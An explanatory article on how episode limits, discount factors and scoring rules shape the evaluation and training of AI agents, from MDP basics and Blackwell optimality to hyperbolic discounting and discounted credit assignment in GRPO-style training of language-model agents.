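# Episode length and discounting in the evaluation of AI agents

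## Episodes, rewards and the discount factor

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result. Most agents in this field are now language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line. To evaluate an agent, evaluators give it a task, let it act up to a limit on steps, tokens or minutes, and score the run. A run from a starting state to an end is called an episode, and the limit is called the episode limit. Some evaluators and many developers also use a discount factor, a number that makes a task completed late count for less than the same task completed early. Depending on the episode limit and the discount factor, an agent that always finishes eventually may score higher or lower than one that finishes immediately but only half the time.

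The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does.

### A robot that fetches the mail

The standard model of acting in sequence is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) illustrates it with an office robot that brings coffee, picks up mail and tidies a laboratory. The state of the office includes where the robot is, whether mail is waiting and whether the robot is carrying any. The robot picks an action, such as moving to the next room, which leads to a new state. Chance affects the new state, since a move may fail one time in ten and new mail can arrive at any moment. A reward is a number that expresses how good the result is. The process is called "Markov" because the state is assumed to contain everything about the past that helps predict what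 comes next.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it has observed. The agent usually observes only part of the state. The robot cannot detect whether mail is waiting until it goes to the mailroom, and a language model that repairs software has seen only the files it has opened. In such cases the policy has to choose actions based on the history of observations.

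Boutilier and colleagues give the robot 10 points at every stage when no mail is waiting and the robot is carrying none. In their example, the mailbox starts empty (10 points), mail arrives, and the robot picks it up, carries it through the hallway to the office and hands it over (another 10 points). The robot earns 20 points over these six stages. If it loses a point for every action except waiting, the total drops to 16.

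The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, each weighted by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k r_k$$

Here r_k is the reward at step k and T is the number of steps. With γ = 1 all rewards count equally, and the mail run is worth 20 points if actions carry no penalty. With γ = 0.9 the 10 points for the delivery, five steps after the start, shrink to 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9, and the run is worth 15.9. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) calls such an agent completely myopic.

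Under this formula, the return from any step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next step. Many learning algorithms use this property to estimate the value of a state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there, before the episode ends. They add the next reward to γ times their own estimate of the following state's value.

### How an episode ends

Some tasks have a finite horizon, meaning that their length is fixed and known in advance, as when a robot works a shift of 200 steps. Only what happens within those steps counts. Other tasks are indefinite. A coffee delivery ends when the coffee reaches the desk or the robot falls, but nobody knows in advance at which step that will happen. Fixing a bug and booking a flight are also indefinite tasks. An unending task has no final state, as when the robot keeps an office supplied with no end date. The sum of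 rewards can then grow without bound, so researchers discount later rewards or use the average reward per step instead.

An episode terminates when the task reaches a final state, after which no reward is possible. It is truncated when it reaches its length limit, even though the task could have continued.

OpenAI Gym, a library of training environments, did not clearly separate termination from truncation. Its widely used successor, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), sends a separate signal for each, because a learning algorithm should expect no further reward after a termination but should estimate the reward that would have followed a truncation. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, follows the same convention.

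A language model's answer can end in the same two ways: the model produces the special token that closes the answer, or it reaches a maximum length. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that, unlike in classical problems, the length of the episode comes from the model's own policy. A model can learn to lengthen or shorten its episodes by writing longer or shorter answers.

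Scores often don't distinguish between an agent that ran out of steps and one that failed. If an agent is still working on a bug when it reaches a 50-step limit, evaluators usually record a zero, even though the agent might have finished at step 51. They record the same score for an agent that broke the program beyond repair at step 12.

### How far ahead a discounted agent looks

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), roughly measures how many steps ahead a discounted agent takes into account. It is the sum of the infinite series of weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, which gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for 0.99, and 1,000 for 0.999. Rewards at or beyond the horizon still count, but their weight keeps shrinking with distance. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has 37% of its full weight, and one 500 steps away has 0.7%.

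How much real time the horizon covers depends on the length of a step. In Murphy's example, a step lasts a tenth of a second, so even γ = 0.95 gives the agent a horizon of only two seconds.

Why discount at all? There are three common answers, and they lead to quite different choices of γ.

The discount factor can express a preference for earlier rewards. Murphy calculates that at γ = 0.99 an agent that earns a reward of 1 after 15 steps gets a return of 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86, while one that needs 17 steps gets 0.84. (Murphy counts the first step as step 1, while the formula above counts it as step 0. This multiplies every return by the same factor and changes no ranking.) Boutilier and colleagues mention the economist's justification, that a reward earned early can be invested. Coffee can't be invested, so for the robot the preference has to come from the person who wants the coffee. On this reading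 γ is a value judgement, and whoever sets it should be able to say how much reward they would give up to avoid a given delay.

Discounting can represent a chance of stopping. Suppose delay doesn't matter, but at each step the process has a probability of 1−γ of stopping for good, for example because a robot breaks down. The probability that it is still running at step k is γ^k, so a reward at that step contributes γ^k r_k on average. The expected undiscounted sum therefore equals the discounted sum, term by term. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the example of γ = 0.95, which corresponds to a mean lifetime of 19 periods. Including the starting period, that makes 20 rewards on average, which equals the effective horizon.

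Under this reading, engineers can estimate γ from data. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process with one time step per hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. The matching γ is about 0.999998, far above the 0.99 of the textbook examples. The equivalence holds only if the chance of stopping is the same at every step and does not depend on what the agent does. A robot that wears out faster when it hurries violates this condition. An ordinary limit of 50 steps per episode also violates it, because the chance of stopping is zero until step 50 and then jumps to one.

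Discounting steadies learning by keeping returns finite. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no return can exceed 100. Without discounting, two policies that keep earning rewards forever would both have infinite returns, and an algorithm could not rank them. Discounting also makes estimates of the return less noisy, because it gives less weight to distant rewards, which depend on more chance events than near ones do. However, it biases the estimates towards the near term.

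*Economic Model Predictive Control* calls it unsatisfactory to justify discounting by the need for a finite sum, since this gives no insight into what the discount factor means. That seems right as far as it goes, because any γ below 1 keeps the sum finite, so the argument gives no reason to choose one value over another. But a developer who lowers γ only to make training work still values the task the same way, and can train an agent at γ = 0.99 and then judge it on the undiscounted total.

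### What counts as a step for a language model

All of these numbers are in steps, and what counts as a step for a language model is a choice. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of training environments for language-model agents, distinguishes three units.

The smallest unit of action is the token, a word or piece of a word. In the MDP that Yang and colleagues describe, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state follows with certainty because the token is added to the end of the text. Episodes then run to thousands of steps, and over that many steps a discount factor that looks mild can nearly eliminate the weight of a late reward. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer keeps a weight of about 0.00004.

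A step can also be a whole response, meaning everything the model writes before it hands over to a user or a tool. A maths question with one answer is then a single-step episode, so γ has no effect. A game or debugging session has one step per turn, and γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 turns. If each turn takes 500 tokens, getting the same horizon with one step per token would require a γ of about 0.99998.

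Developers can also treat the whole interaction, with all its turns and tool calls, as one action. This suits GRPO, a popular training method that compares several attempts at the same task by their total reward. Liu and colleagues point out that this effectively fixes γ at 1, which removes the incentive to solve a problem quickly. They also note that it gives up separate rewards for each turn, so a good move early in a failed attempt earns no credit.

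Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1, which means no discounting. Answers have a maximum length, so the return is finite even without discounting. The only reward usually comes at the end, for instance 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. With γ = 1, a correct answer of 200 tokens therefore earns the same return as one of 20,000 tokens. A lower γ would favour the shorter answer, but Yang and colleagues describe this option as largely unexplored.

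### Three places where time enters

Time can affect an agent's evaluation through the training objective, the episode limit and the scoring formula. The training objective includes the discount factor γ and the episode length used during training. The episode limit is how long the evaluators let the agent run in the test. The scoring formula turns the run into a number, and it may count only successes, subtract a penalty for each step or discount later rewards. Different people often choose these three, and their choices may not match.

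A game from Liu and colleagues makes the difference easy to compute. The agent has to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each wrong guess it learns whether the number is larger or smaller. An agent that halves the remaining range every time needs at most six turns. Another agent guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches the number. The results below assume that all 50 numbers are equally likely. The last row gives the discounted completion score, which is the average of γ to the power of the completion step (here a turn), with unfinished runs counted as zero.

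| Measure | Counting up from 1 | Halving the range |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, limit of 50 turns | 100% | 100% |
| Success rate, limit of 10 turns | 20% | 100% |
| Discounted completion score, γ = 0.9 per turn, limit of 50 turns | 0.18 | 0.60 |

The counting agent follows the same policy in every row. Suppose its developers trained it with γ = 1, a limit of 50 turns and a reward of 1 for finding the number. It then received the same return as the halving agent, so training did not push it to change. Evaluators who allow only ten turns will measure a success rate of 20%. That is the right figure if a user needs the number within ten turns, but it does not show that the agent cannot find the number.

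Developers can encourage the halving strategy in more than one way. Liu and colleagues lowered γ in training. They note that earlier work with GRPO, which lacks that option, adjusted the maximum number of turns instead.

### METR's time horizon is not an episode limit

The 50% task-completion time horizon is a well-known measure of AI agents that is easy to confuse with the concepts above because it is given in minutes and hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses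 50%.

METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes therefore does not mean that it worked, or could work, for that long on its own.Ombining separate tasks does not lengthen the task in this sense either. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, although an agent that had to solve them all in one episode would need a very high limit on episode length.

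The episode limit is a separate setting in METR's procedure. METR runs the agent six times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time for each run, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. If the limit is too tight, the agent fails tasks it could have solved, which lowers the time horizon that METR measures.

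## How discounting trades speed against the chance of finishing

For example, an agent might have two ways to attempt a task that gives a reward of 1 on completion and nothing otherwise. The fast route finishes in 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.80. The careful route takes 20 steps, because the agent checks its work, and succeeds with probability 0.95. A failed attempt on either route ends the episode.

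With discount factor γ, the discounted completion score is 0.80γ⁵ for the fast route and 0.95γ²⁰ for the careful one.

| γ | Fast route | Careful route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.950 |
| 0.99 | 0.761 | 0.777 |
| 0.95 | 0.619 | 0.341 |

The order flips somewhere between 0.99 and 0.95. Setting the two scores equal gives the point where it does:

$$0.80\,\gamma^{5} = 0.95\,\gamma^{20} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma^{15} = \frac{0.80}{0.95} \approx 0.842 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma \approx 0.989$$

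If the longer of two routes is more likely to succeed, the routes tie at γ = (p₁/p₂)^(1/(n₂−n₁)), where p₁ and n₁ are the success probability and length of the shorter route, and p₂ and n₂ are those of the longer one. This value depends only on the ratio of the probabilities and the difference in length, so routes of 105 and 120 steps tie at the same γ as routes of 5 and 20 steps with the same probabilities.

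Under this formula, fifteen extra steps are worth taking only if they multiply the chance of success by more than 1/γ¹⁵. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 1.16, and the careful route multiplies the chance by 1.19, so it is slightly better. At γ = 0.95 the factor is 2.16, which no route could reach because it would raise the chance of success from 0.80 to more than 1.

An agent whose effective horizon is longer than the task may still choose a faster route over one that is more likely to succeed. With γ = 0.98, the effective horizon is 50 steps, which is longer than either route, but the agent prefers the fast one, by 0.723 to 0.634. The two routes tie when the effective horizon is 88 steps.

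This all assumes that the agent can't try again after it fails. If it could, it would have time for four fast attempts in 20 steps and would succeed with probability 0.998. Retrying the fast route would then beat the careful route at every γ. Discounting creates a conflict between speed and success only where mistakes are hard to undo or the agent can't tell that it has made one.

### A discount is a random episode limit

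*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) restates the link between discounting and a constant chance of stopping by treating a discounted total as equivalent to an undiscounted total over an episode of random length. Discounting a completion score is therefore exactly equivalent to putting a random limit on episode length.

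Let τ be the step at which the agent completes the task, with τ = ∞ if it never does. Suppose an evaluator draws the episode limit at random, choosing a limit of t steps with probability (1−γ)γᵗ for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1. The run succeeds if the limit is at least τ, and the probability of that is

$$(1-\gamma)\left(\gamma^{\tau} + \gamma^{\tau+1} + \gamma^{\tau+2} + \dots\right) = \gamma^{\tau}$$

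The weight that discounting gives to a completion at step τ is therefore the probability that a randomly drawn limit leaves enough time for it. Averaging over runs gives

$$E[\gamma^{\tau}] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{t}\,P(\tau \le t)$$

P(τ ≤ t) is the success rate under a limit of t steps. The success-by-limit curve plots this rate against t. A test with a fixed limit measures one point on the curve, while the discounted completion score is a weighted average of the whole curve.

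At γ = 0.99, 4.9% of the drawn limits are shorter than 5 steps, too short for either route to finish. Another 13.3% are between 5 and 19 steps, long enough for only the fast route. The remaining 81.8% leave time for both. The fast route therefore scores 0.80 × (0.133 + 0.818) = 0.761 and the careful route 0.95 × 0.818 = 0.777, as before. At γ = 0.95, the share of limits that allow only the fast route grows to 41.5% and the share that allow both shrinks to 35.8%, so the fast route scores higher.

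If one agent's curve is at least as high as another's at every limit, it scores at least as well at every γ. The ranking can depend on γ only if the curves cross, as they do here between 19 and 20 steps. Readers can work out the score for any γ from a published curve, but they can't recover the curve from a single score. For example, a score of 0.76 at γ = 0.99 could come from an agent that succeeds 80% of the time in 5 steps, or from one that always succeeds in about 27 steps.

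A γ of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, but it also differs from a fixed limit of 100 steps. The random limits average 99 steps, but half are shorter than 69 and one in ten is 229 or longer. Under a fixed limit of 100 steps, the two routes score 0.80 and 0.95, with no credit for speed.

The identity holds only if the agent does not know which limit the evaluator has drawn. An agent that knew would take the fast route when it had fewer than 20 steps and the careful route otherwise. At γ = 0.99 it would score 0.883, better than either route alone. A discount gives the agent no such limit to plan for, because the chance of being stopped at the next step is the same however long the run has lasted.

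Evaluators who discount usually also impose a fixed limit of H steps. The calculation is then the same, except that any drawn limit longer than H is cut to H.

### When discounting leaves the ranking unchanged

Discounting rewards speed only in some cases, which Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) identify in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*. They study several agents acting at once, each with a goal such as reaching a target without ever colliding. Their results on discounting hold for every combination of strategies, so they also cover an agent acting alone.

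Suppose every episode lasts exactly H steps and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if it has met its goal. An agent that succeeds at step 5 still receives its reward at step H. The expected return is therefore γ^H times the probability of success. Since γ^H is the same for every policy, discounting does not change the ranking of policies.

With H = 100 and γ = 0.95, for example, the fast route scores 0.0047 and the careful route scores 0.0056. If the episode ends on completion, the fast route scores higher with the same γ, at 0.619 against 0.341. The two set-ups differ only in when the reward arrives.

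Most agent tasks end on completion, and there the discounted score mixes speed with success. Adalat and colleagues bound the distortion. A success arrives at step H at the latest, so its weight lies between γ^H and 1. If p is the probability of success, then

$$\gamma^{H} p \;\le\; E[\gamma^{\tau}\,;\ \text{success}] \;\le\; p$$

where the middle term counts only successful runs. The score therefore falls short of the success rate by at most 1 − γ^H. To keep the shortfall below a tolerance ξ, it is enough to choose

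$$\gamma \;\ge\; (1-\xi)^{1/H}$$

For a limit of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.05, this gives γ ≥ 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.9995. The effective horizon is then roughly 1,950 steps, almost twenty times the episode limit. Keeping 1−γ at or below ξ/H is a simpler rule that is always safe. For an answer of up to 10,000 tokens, with one step per token, the same tolerance requires a γ of about 0.999995.

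A small error in the score guarantees the right order only for policies whose success rates differ by more than ξ. The two routes differ by 0.15, so with a limit of 20 steps, the bound guarantees that the careful route ranks first if γ ≥ 0.992. The routes actually tie at γ = 0.989. The bound is stricter than necessary here because it covers the worst case, in which one policy succeeds only at the last step and its rival succeeds immediately.

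Someone who cares only about the success rate can avoid the calculation. As Adalat and colleagues note, γ = 1 optimises it exactly.

### Blackwell optimality

Developers often care about speed, but not enough to accept a lower chance of success for it. Blackwell optimality, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, captures this preference. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best policy for every γ close enough to 1.

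In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models that reason before they answer. They prove that when the only reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful runs on average.

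The reason is visible in an approximation. When γ is close to 1, γ^τ is close to 1 − (1−γ)τ. For a policy with success probability p, whose successful runs take L steps on average, the score is then

$$E[\gamma^{\tau}] \approx p - (1-\gamma)\,p\,L$$

As γ approaches 1, the second term shrinks towards zero, so differences in p determine the ranking. If two policies have the same p, they differ only in the second term, so the one with shorter episodes ranks higher.

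Ayoub and colleagues give an example with three policies. Two always succeed and take either three or four steps, but one of them takes four steps more often. The third finishes in two steps but succeeds only some of the time. With any γ below 1, the quicker reliable policy scores higher than the slower one. With a low enough γ, the two-step policy scores higher than both. If the two-step policy succeeds 90% of the time and the quicker reliable policy takes four steps 20% of the time, this happens when γ is below about 0.915.

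The result requires a finite limit on episode length, finitely many states and actions, and a single reward at the end that depends only on whether the final state is a success. Having finitely many policies to choose from is enough to guarantee a threshold above which the set of best policies no longer changes. The difference between two policies' scores is then a polynomial in γ, which can change sign only finitely many times, and above the last change the policies stay in the same order. The highest of these thresholds is called the Blackwell discount factor. If the fast and careful routes are the only options, it is 0.989, the value of γ at which they tie.

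Without the condition on the number of policies, there may be no threshold. For example, an agent might be able to adjust its caution continuously, so that reducing its effort by a small amount x saves 15x steps and lowers its success probability by only x². At every γ below 1, the saving outweighs the loss when x is small enough, so the best policy always gives up a little success and no threshold exists. This could happen with a neural network, because its weights are continuous.

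Ayoub and colleagues deal with this by analyzing the model as they deploy it, where it always chooses its most probable next token. That leaves finitely many possible policies, and they derive an upper limit on the threshold. But the limit depends on the number of states, which for a language model is the number of texts it might produce, so the formula gives no usable number. In their experiments, they instead search for the lowest γ that keeps accuracy on the training problems at its undiscounted level.

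The threshold also varies by task. For a finite set of tasks, a developer needs a γ above the highest threshold in the set, so a single task with two nearly equal policies can force the developer to use a γ very close to 1.

L is the length of successful runs only. Ayoub and colleagues describe the result as minimising mean response length, but the theorem gives no reason to shorten failed runs. A Blackwell-optimal policy could solve every solvable problem as quickly as possible and still run to the length limit on every problem it can't solve.

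### Four ways to value speed

Discounting is one of several ways to make a score favor speed. An evaluator can also subtract a fixed penalty for each step, set a hard deadline, or use path-length weighting, which multiplies success by the shortest possible length divided by the actual length. The table shows how all four methods score the two routes and a task that nobody can finish, such as fixing a bug in a file that does not exist. Failed attempts are assumed to take as many steps as successful ones on the same route, and the shortest possible length is assumed to be 5 steps.

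| Scoring rule | Fast route | Careful route | Impossible task, agent stops after 1 step | Impossible task, agent runs for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, γ = 0.99 | 0.761 | 0.777 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of 0.01 per step | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.01 | −1.00 |
| Deadline at 10 steps | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path-length weighting | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

Only the step cost gives an agent that recognises an impossible task a better score than one that wastes 100 steps on it. The discount and the deadline give both agents zero. Path-length weighting either gives both zero or is undefined, since an impossible task has no shortest path.

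The same feature makes the step penalty risky on hard tasks. An attempt is worth making only if its chance of success exceeds its expected total penalty. At 0.01 per step, an agent should refuse a 20-step attempt that works less than 20% of the time, even though trying would be only a minor inconvenience to the user. A discounted agent with nothing else to gain would always try, since a small chance of a late reward is still better than zero. If giving up correctly matters, evaluators can reward it directly, for example by giving a small reward for reporting that the task is impossible. Discounting makes this reward worth more the sooner the agent reports.

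Ayoub and colleagues write that a small cost per step is equivalent to discounting in their setting. This is exactly true for one version of the cost. If the agent pays 1 at every step until it succeeds, and those payments are themselves discounted, its total is

$$-\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1}\right) = -\frac{1-\gamma^{\tau}}{1-\gamma}$$

This ranks policies by the average of γ^τ, as the discounted completion score does, but only if a failed run keeps accumulating penalties forever. With an ordinary, undiscounted penalty, the total stops growing when a failed run ends, so failing quickly incurs a smaller penalty than failing slowly. The two rules then rank policies differently, as the table shows.

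The rules also differ in how they score uncertain completion times. An agent that always finishes at step 50 has the same average completion time as one that finishes at step 10 or step 90 with equal probability, so a step cost ranks them equally. At γ = 0.99, the steady agent scores 0.605 and the erratic one 0.655, because finishing 40 steps early gains more than finishing 40 steps late loses. A deadline at step 50 reverses this ranking, giving the steady agent 1 and the erratic one 0.5. A discounted score can therefore mislead a user who needs predictable completion times.

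Path-length weighting measures delay relative to the length of the task. Taking twice the shortest length halves the score, whether that means 5 extra steps or 500. This makes tasks of very different sizes comparable, but it requires a good estimate of the shortest length, and a few extra steps greatly reduce the score on a short task. The careful route's 15 extra steps cut its score by three quarters. If the shortest length were 100 steps, and the quicker route took 100 and the careful route 115, the careful route would score higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.80.

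The right rule depends on how delay harms the user. A step cost suits computation that someone pays for by the step, and a deadline suits a result that is useless after a certain time. Discounting suits a task that might be called off at any moment.

### Postponing a loss

Discounting encourages an agent to collect positive rewards sooner, but it also encourages the agent to delay losses. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 1 counts as −0.90 at step 10 and −0.37 at step 100, so an agent that can't prevent the loss still gains by delaying it.

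An agent that discounts future rewards will accept a larger loss if it comes later. Suppose an agent that maintains a server can restart it now, at a loss of 1, or leave it to crash in 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, the agent prefers the crash as long as the resulting loss is less than 1/0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7. This is reasonable if there is a real chance that someone will switch the server off in the meantime. But if the developer chose γ = 0.99 only to make training stable, the agent may accept a larger loss for a delay that nobody wanted.

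The other rules treat later losses differently. A fixed step penalty counts a later loss at full weight if the episode is still running when it occurs. Under any rule, an episode limit excludes losses that occur after it. Path-length weighting leaves out losses unless the evaluators count them as failures. Safety evaluations would have to test how much this matters for delayed harm.

### Hyperbolic discounting and preference reversal

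The exponential discounting used so far treats a step of delay the same whether it comes now or a year from now. People and animals often behave differently. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. Many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but many would wait the extra day if offered $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366. This is a preference reversal, because after a year the second choice becomes the first.

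Hyperbolic discounting produces such reversals. It gives a reward after t steps the weight

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

where k sets how steeply the weight falls. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, compare the cost of a single step at different times. With k = 1, the step from t = 0 to t = 1 halves a reward's value, while the step from t = 9 to t = 10 leaves 10/11 of it.

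The ranking of the two routes reverses in the same way. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05, the fast route scores 0.80/1.25 = 0.64 and the careful one 0.95/2 = 0.475. If both routes begin after 100 steps of shared preparation, the careful route scores higher when judged from the start of that preparation, 0.136 to 0.128. An agent that recalculates as it goes will therefore plan to take the careful route, then switch to the fast one once fewer than 55 steps of preparation remain. Under exponential discounting, the preparation multiplies both scores by the same factor, so the plan never changes.

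Fedus and colleagues take a rational case for hyperbolic discounting from the work of the biologist Peter Sozou. Exponential discounting fits a known, constant risk of being stopped. If the agent doesn't know the risk, surviving a long time is evidence that it is low, so later steps deserve a milder discount. When the unknown rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving t steps is exactly 1/(1+kt). A hyperbolic score, like an exponential one, is a success rate averaged over random episode limits, but more of those limits are very long.

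Fedus and colleagues tested this in a simple environment called Pathworld. The agent chooses one path and follows it until it reaches the end or dies. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at its end, so path 3 gives a reward of 3 after 9 steps and path 4 gives 4 after 16. During training the agent cannot die, and it learns the discounted value of each path. In the test, rewards are not discounted, but each episode has its own hidden risk of death per step, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean k = 0.05.

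When the agent's hyperbolic discount matched this distribution, its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single γ. For example, a path with a reward of 10 and a length of 100 steps is worth 10/(1+5) ≈ 1.67 under the uncertain risk, but an agent with γ = 0.975 values it at only 0.80.

The experiment is better evidence about value estimates than about decisions. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with γ = 0.975 picks the best path and would go wrong only if it had to compare the others. The advantage of hyperbolic discounting also depends on knowing the distribution of the risk. The hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.814 when k was half the true value and to 0.493 when k was double, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ. When the true risk came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent's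 error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

An agent that acted on hyperbolic values outperformed a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 Atari games. But Fedus and colleagues found no significant difference between this agent and one that learned values for many discount factors and then acted on ordinary exponential values. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning over several time scales rather than from acting on hyperbolic values.

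Moghimi and colleagues point out a further problem with the agent in those experiments. It chooses its action from the current state alone, ignoring elapsed time, so in effect it restarts the clock at every step. In the example with shared preparation, it would always take the fast route at the fork, even though the careful plan looked best at the start. Moghimi and colleagues' agent tracks elapsed time and keeps the objective it had at step zero. It did better than the version that restarts the clock in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18%. Both versions used hyperbolic discounting, so the comparison supports tracking elapsed time under hyperbolic discounting but does not show that hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential discounting.

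## What discounting does when language-model agents are trained

During training, the discount factor γ affects which actions an agent learns to repeat. The main studies below score their trained agents on success without discounting, so γ can change the test results only by changing what the agent learned.

### How credit reaches each turn

After a batch of attempts, training compares the return from each turn onwards with a reference value, such as the average return. The turn's advantage is the return minus the reference value. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

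Suppose the only reward is R = 1 for a success, and it arrives at turn T. The return from turn t is then

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R$$

The last turn gets the full reward, and each earlier turn gets γ times the reward of the turn after it. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares a success in 5 turns with one in 20. The table extends this example, which uses turn 3 and γ = 0.995.

| Turn | γ = 1 | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.95 |
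|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 of a 5-turn success | 1 | 0.980 | 0.815 |
| Turn 1 of a 20-turn success | 1 | 0.909 | 0.377 |
| Turn 3 of a 5-turn success | 1 | 0.990 | 0.903 |
| Turn 3 of a 20-turn success | 1 | 0.918 | 0.418 |

Training therefore reinforces a shorter success more strongly, and it can even discourage the opening turns of a longer one. At γ = 0.95, the 25 turns of the two attempts have an average return of 0.694. With that average as the reference value, all five turns of the short attempt have a positive advantage. Only the last eight turns of the long attempt do, so training discourages the first twelve even though the attempt succeeded.

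Failures in the batch weaken this effect. Adding a failed 20-turn attempt to the other two lowers the average to 0.386, which leaves only the first turn of the long success with a negative advantage, and a very small one. The pressure against long attempts is therefore strongest on tasks the agent already solves reliably.

### The dispute over discounting in GRPO

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, gets its reference value from a group of attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt i is

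$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every turn in an attempt gets the same advantage. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Liu and colleagues object that treating the whole interaction as one action fixes γ at 1. To compare individual turns the way it compares whole interactions, GRPO would need several fresh attempts from every turn, then several more from every turn of those, so the number of attempts would grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues instead drop the groups and standardise the discounted returns of all turns in a batch. In their benchmark, GRPO did reasonably well on single-turn reasoning problems but fell behind on the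 number-guessing game and Sudoku, where the agent earns rewards along the way.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, report that Wang and Ammanabrolu's *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also considers γ below 1 incompatible with group-based training over several turns. Yet several methods combine the two:

- Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and then apply GRPO. All tokens of an answer still share one advantage, but a shorter correct answer gets a higher one.
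- Chen and colleagues pool the turns of all attempts at a question and standardise their discounted returns.
- *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also discounts turn by turn and normalises across a shared pool of turns. It calls the choice of γ crucial.
- GiGPO, which *SIRI* (2026) describes, compares the discounted returns of actions that different attempts took from the same state. It adds the result to the usual comparison of whole attempts.

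So the incompatibility applies to plain GRPO, which uses one undiscounted total per attempt. Using groups complicates discounting but doesn't rule it out.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group can cancel the effect of moving γ closer to 1. Suppose a group contains two correct answers, of 100 and 200 tokens. They earn 0.990 and 0.980 at γ = 0.9999, and 0.999 and 0.998 at γ = 0.99999. Standardising turns both pairs into +1 and −1. When every attempt in a group succeeds, a γ closer to 1 therefore does not weaken the preference for short answers, unless another reward, such as one for formatting, adds variation.

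When a method adds a discounted comparison of turns to an undiscounted comparison of attempts, the two parts optimise the same objective only when γ = 1, as Ma and colleagues point out about their own method.

*Turn-PPO* (2025) does without groups. It trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the discounted return from each turn and calculates advantages from its predictions, so the method depends on the critic's accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a turn-level method of this kind had the best result on the harder Sudoku task but did poorly on Minesweeper, and they suggest that the critic is hard to learn.

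### Shorter runs at similar accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested discounting on their number-guessing game by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, with several values of γ. Lower values led to fewer turns, and the average approached log₂(50) ≈ 5.6, which they give as the optimum for binary search. An agent that always halves the range would average about 4.9 turns, because it sometimes guesses the number early. Counting up from 1 averages 25.5. Speed and success don't conflict in this game, since halving the range finds the number sooner without any risk.

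Ayoub and colleagues studied mathematical reasoning, where a step is a token and the agent answers once, without interacting with an environment. They trained two models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on the harder MATH set. They trained two larger models on part of the DeepScaleR collection and tested them on four other problem sets. Accuracy is the percentage of problems the model solves at the first attempt.

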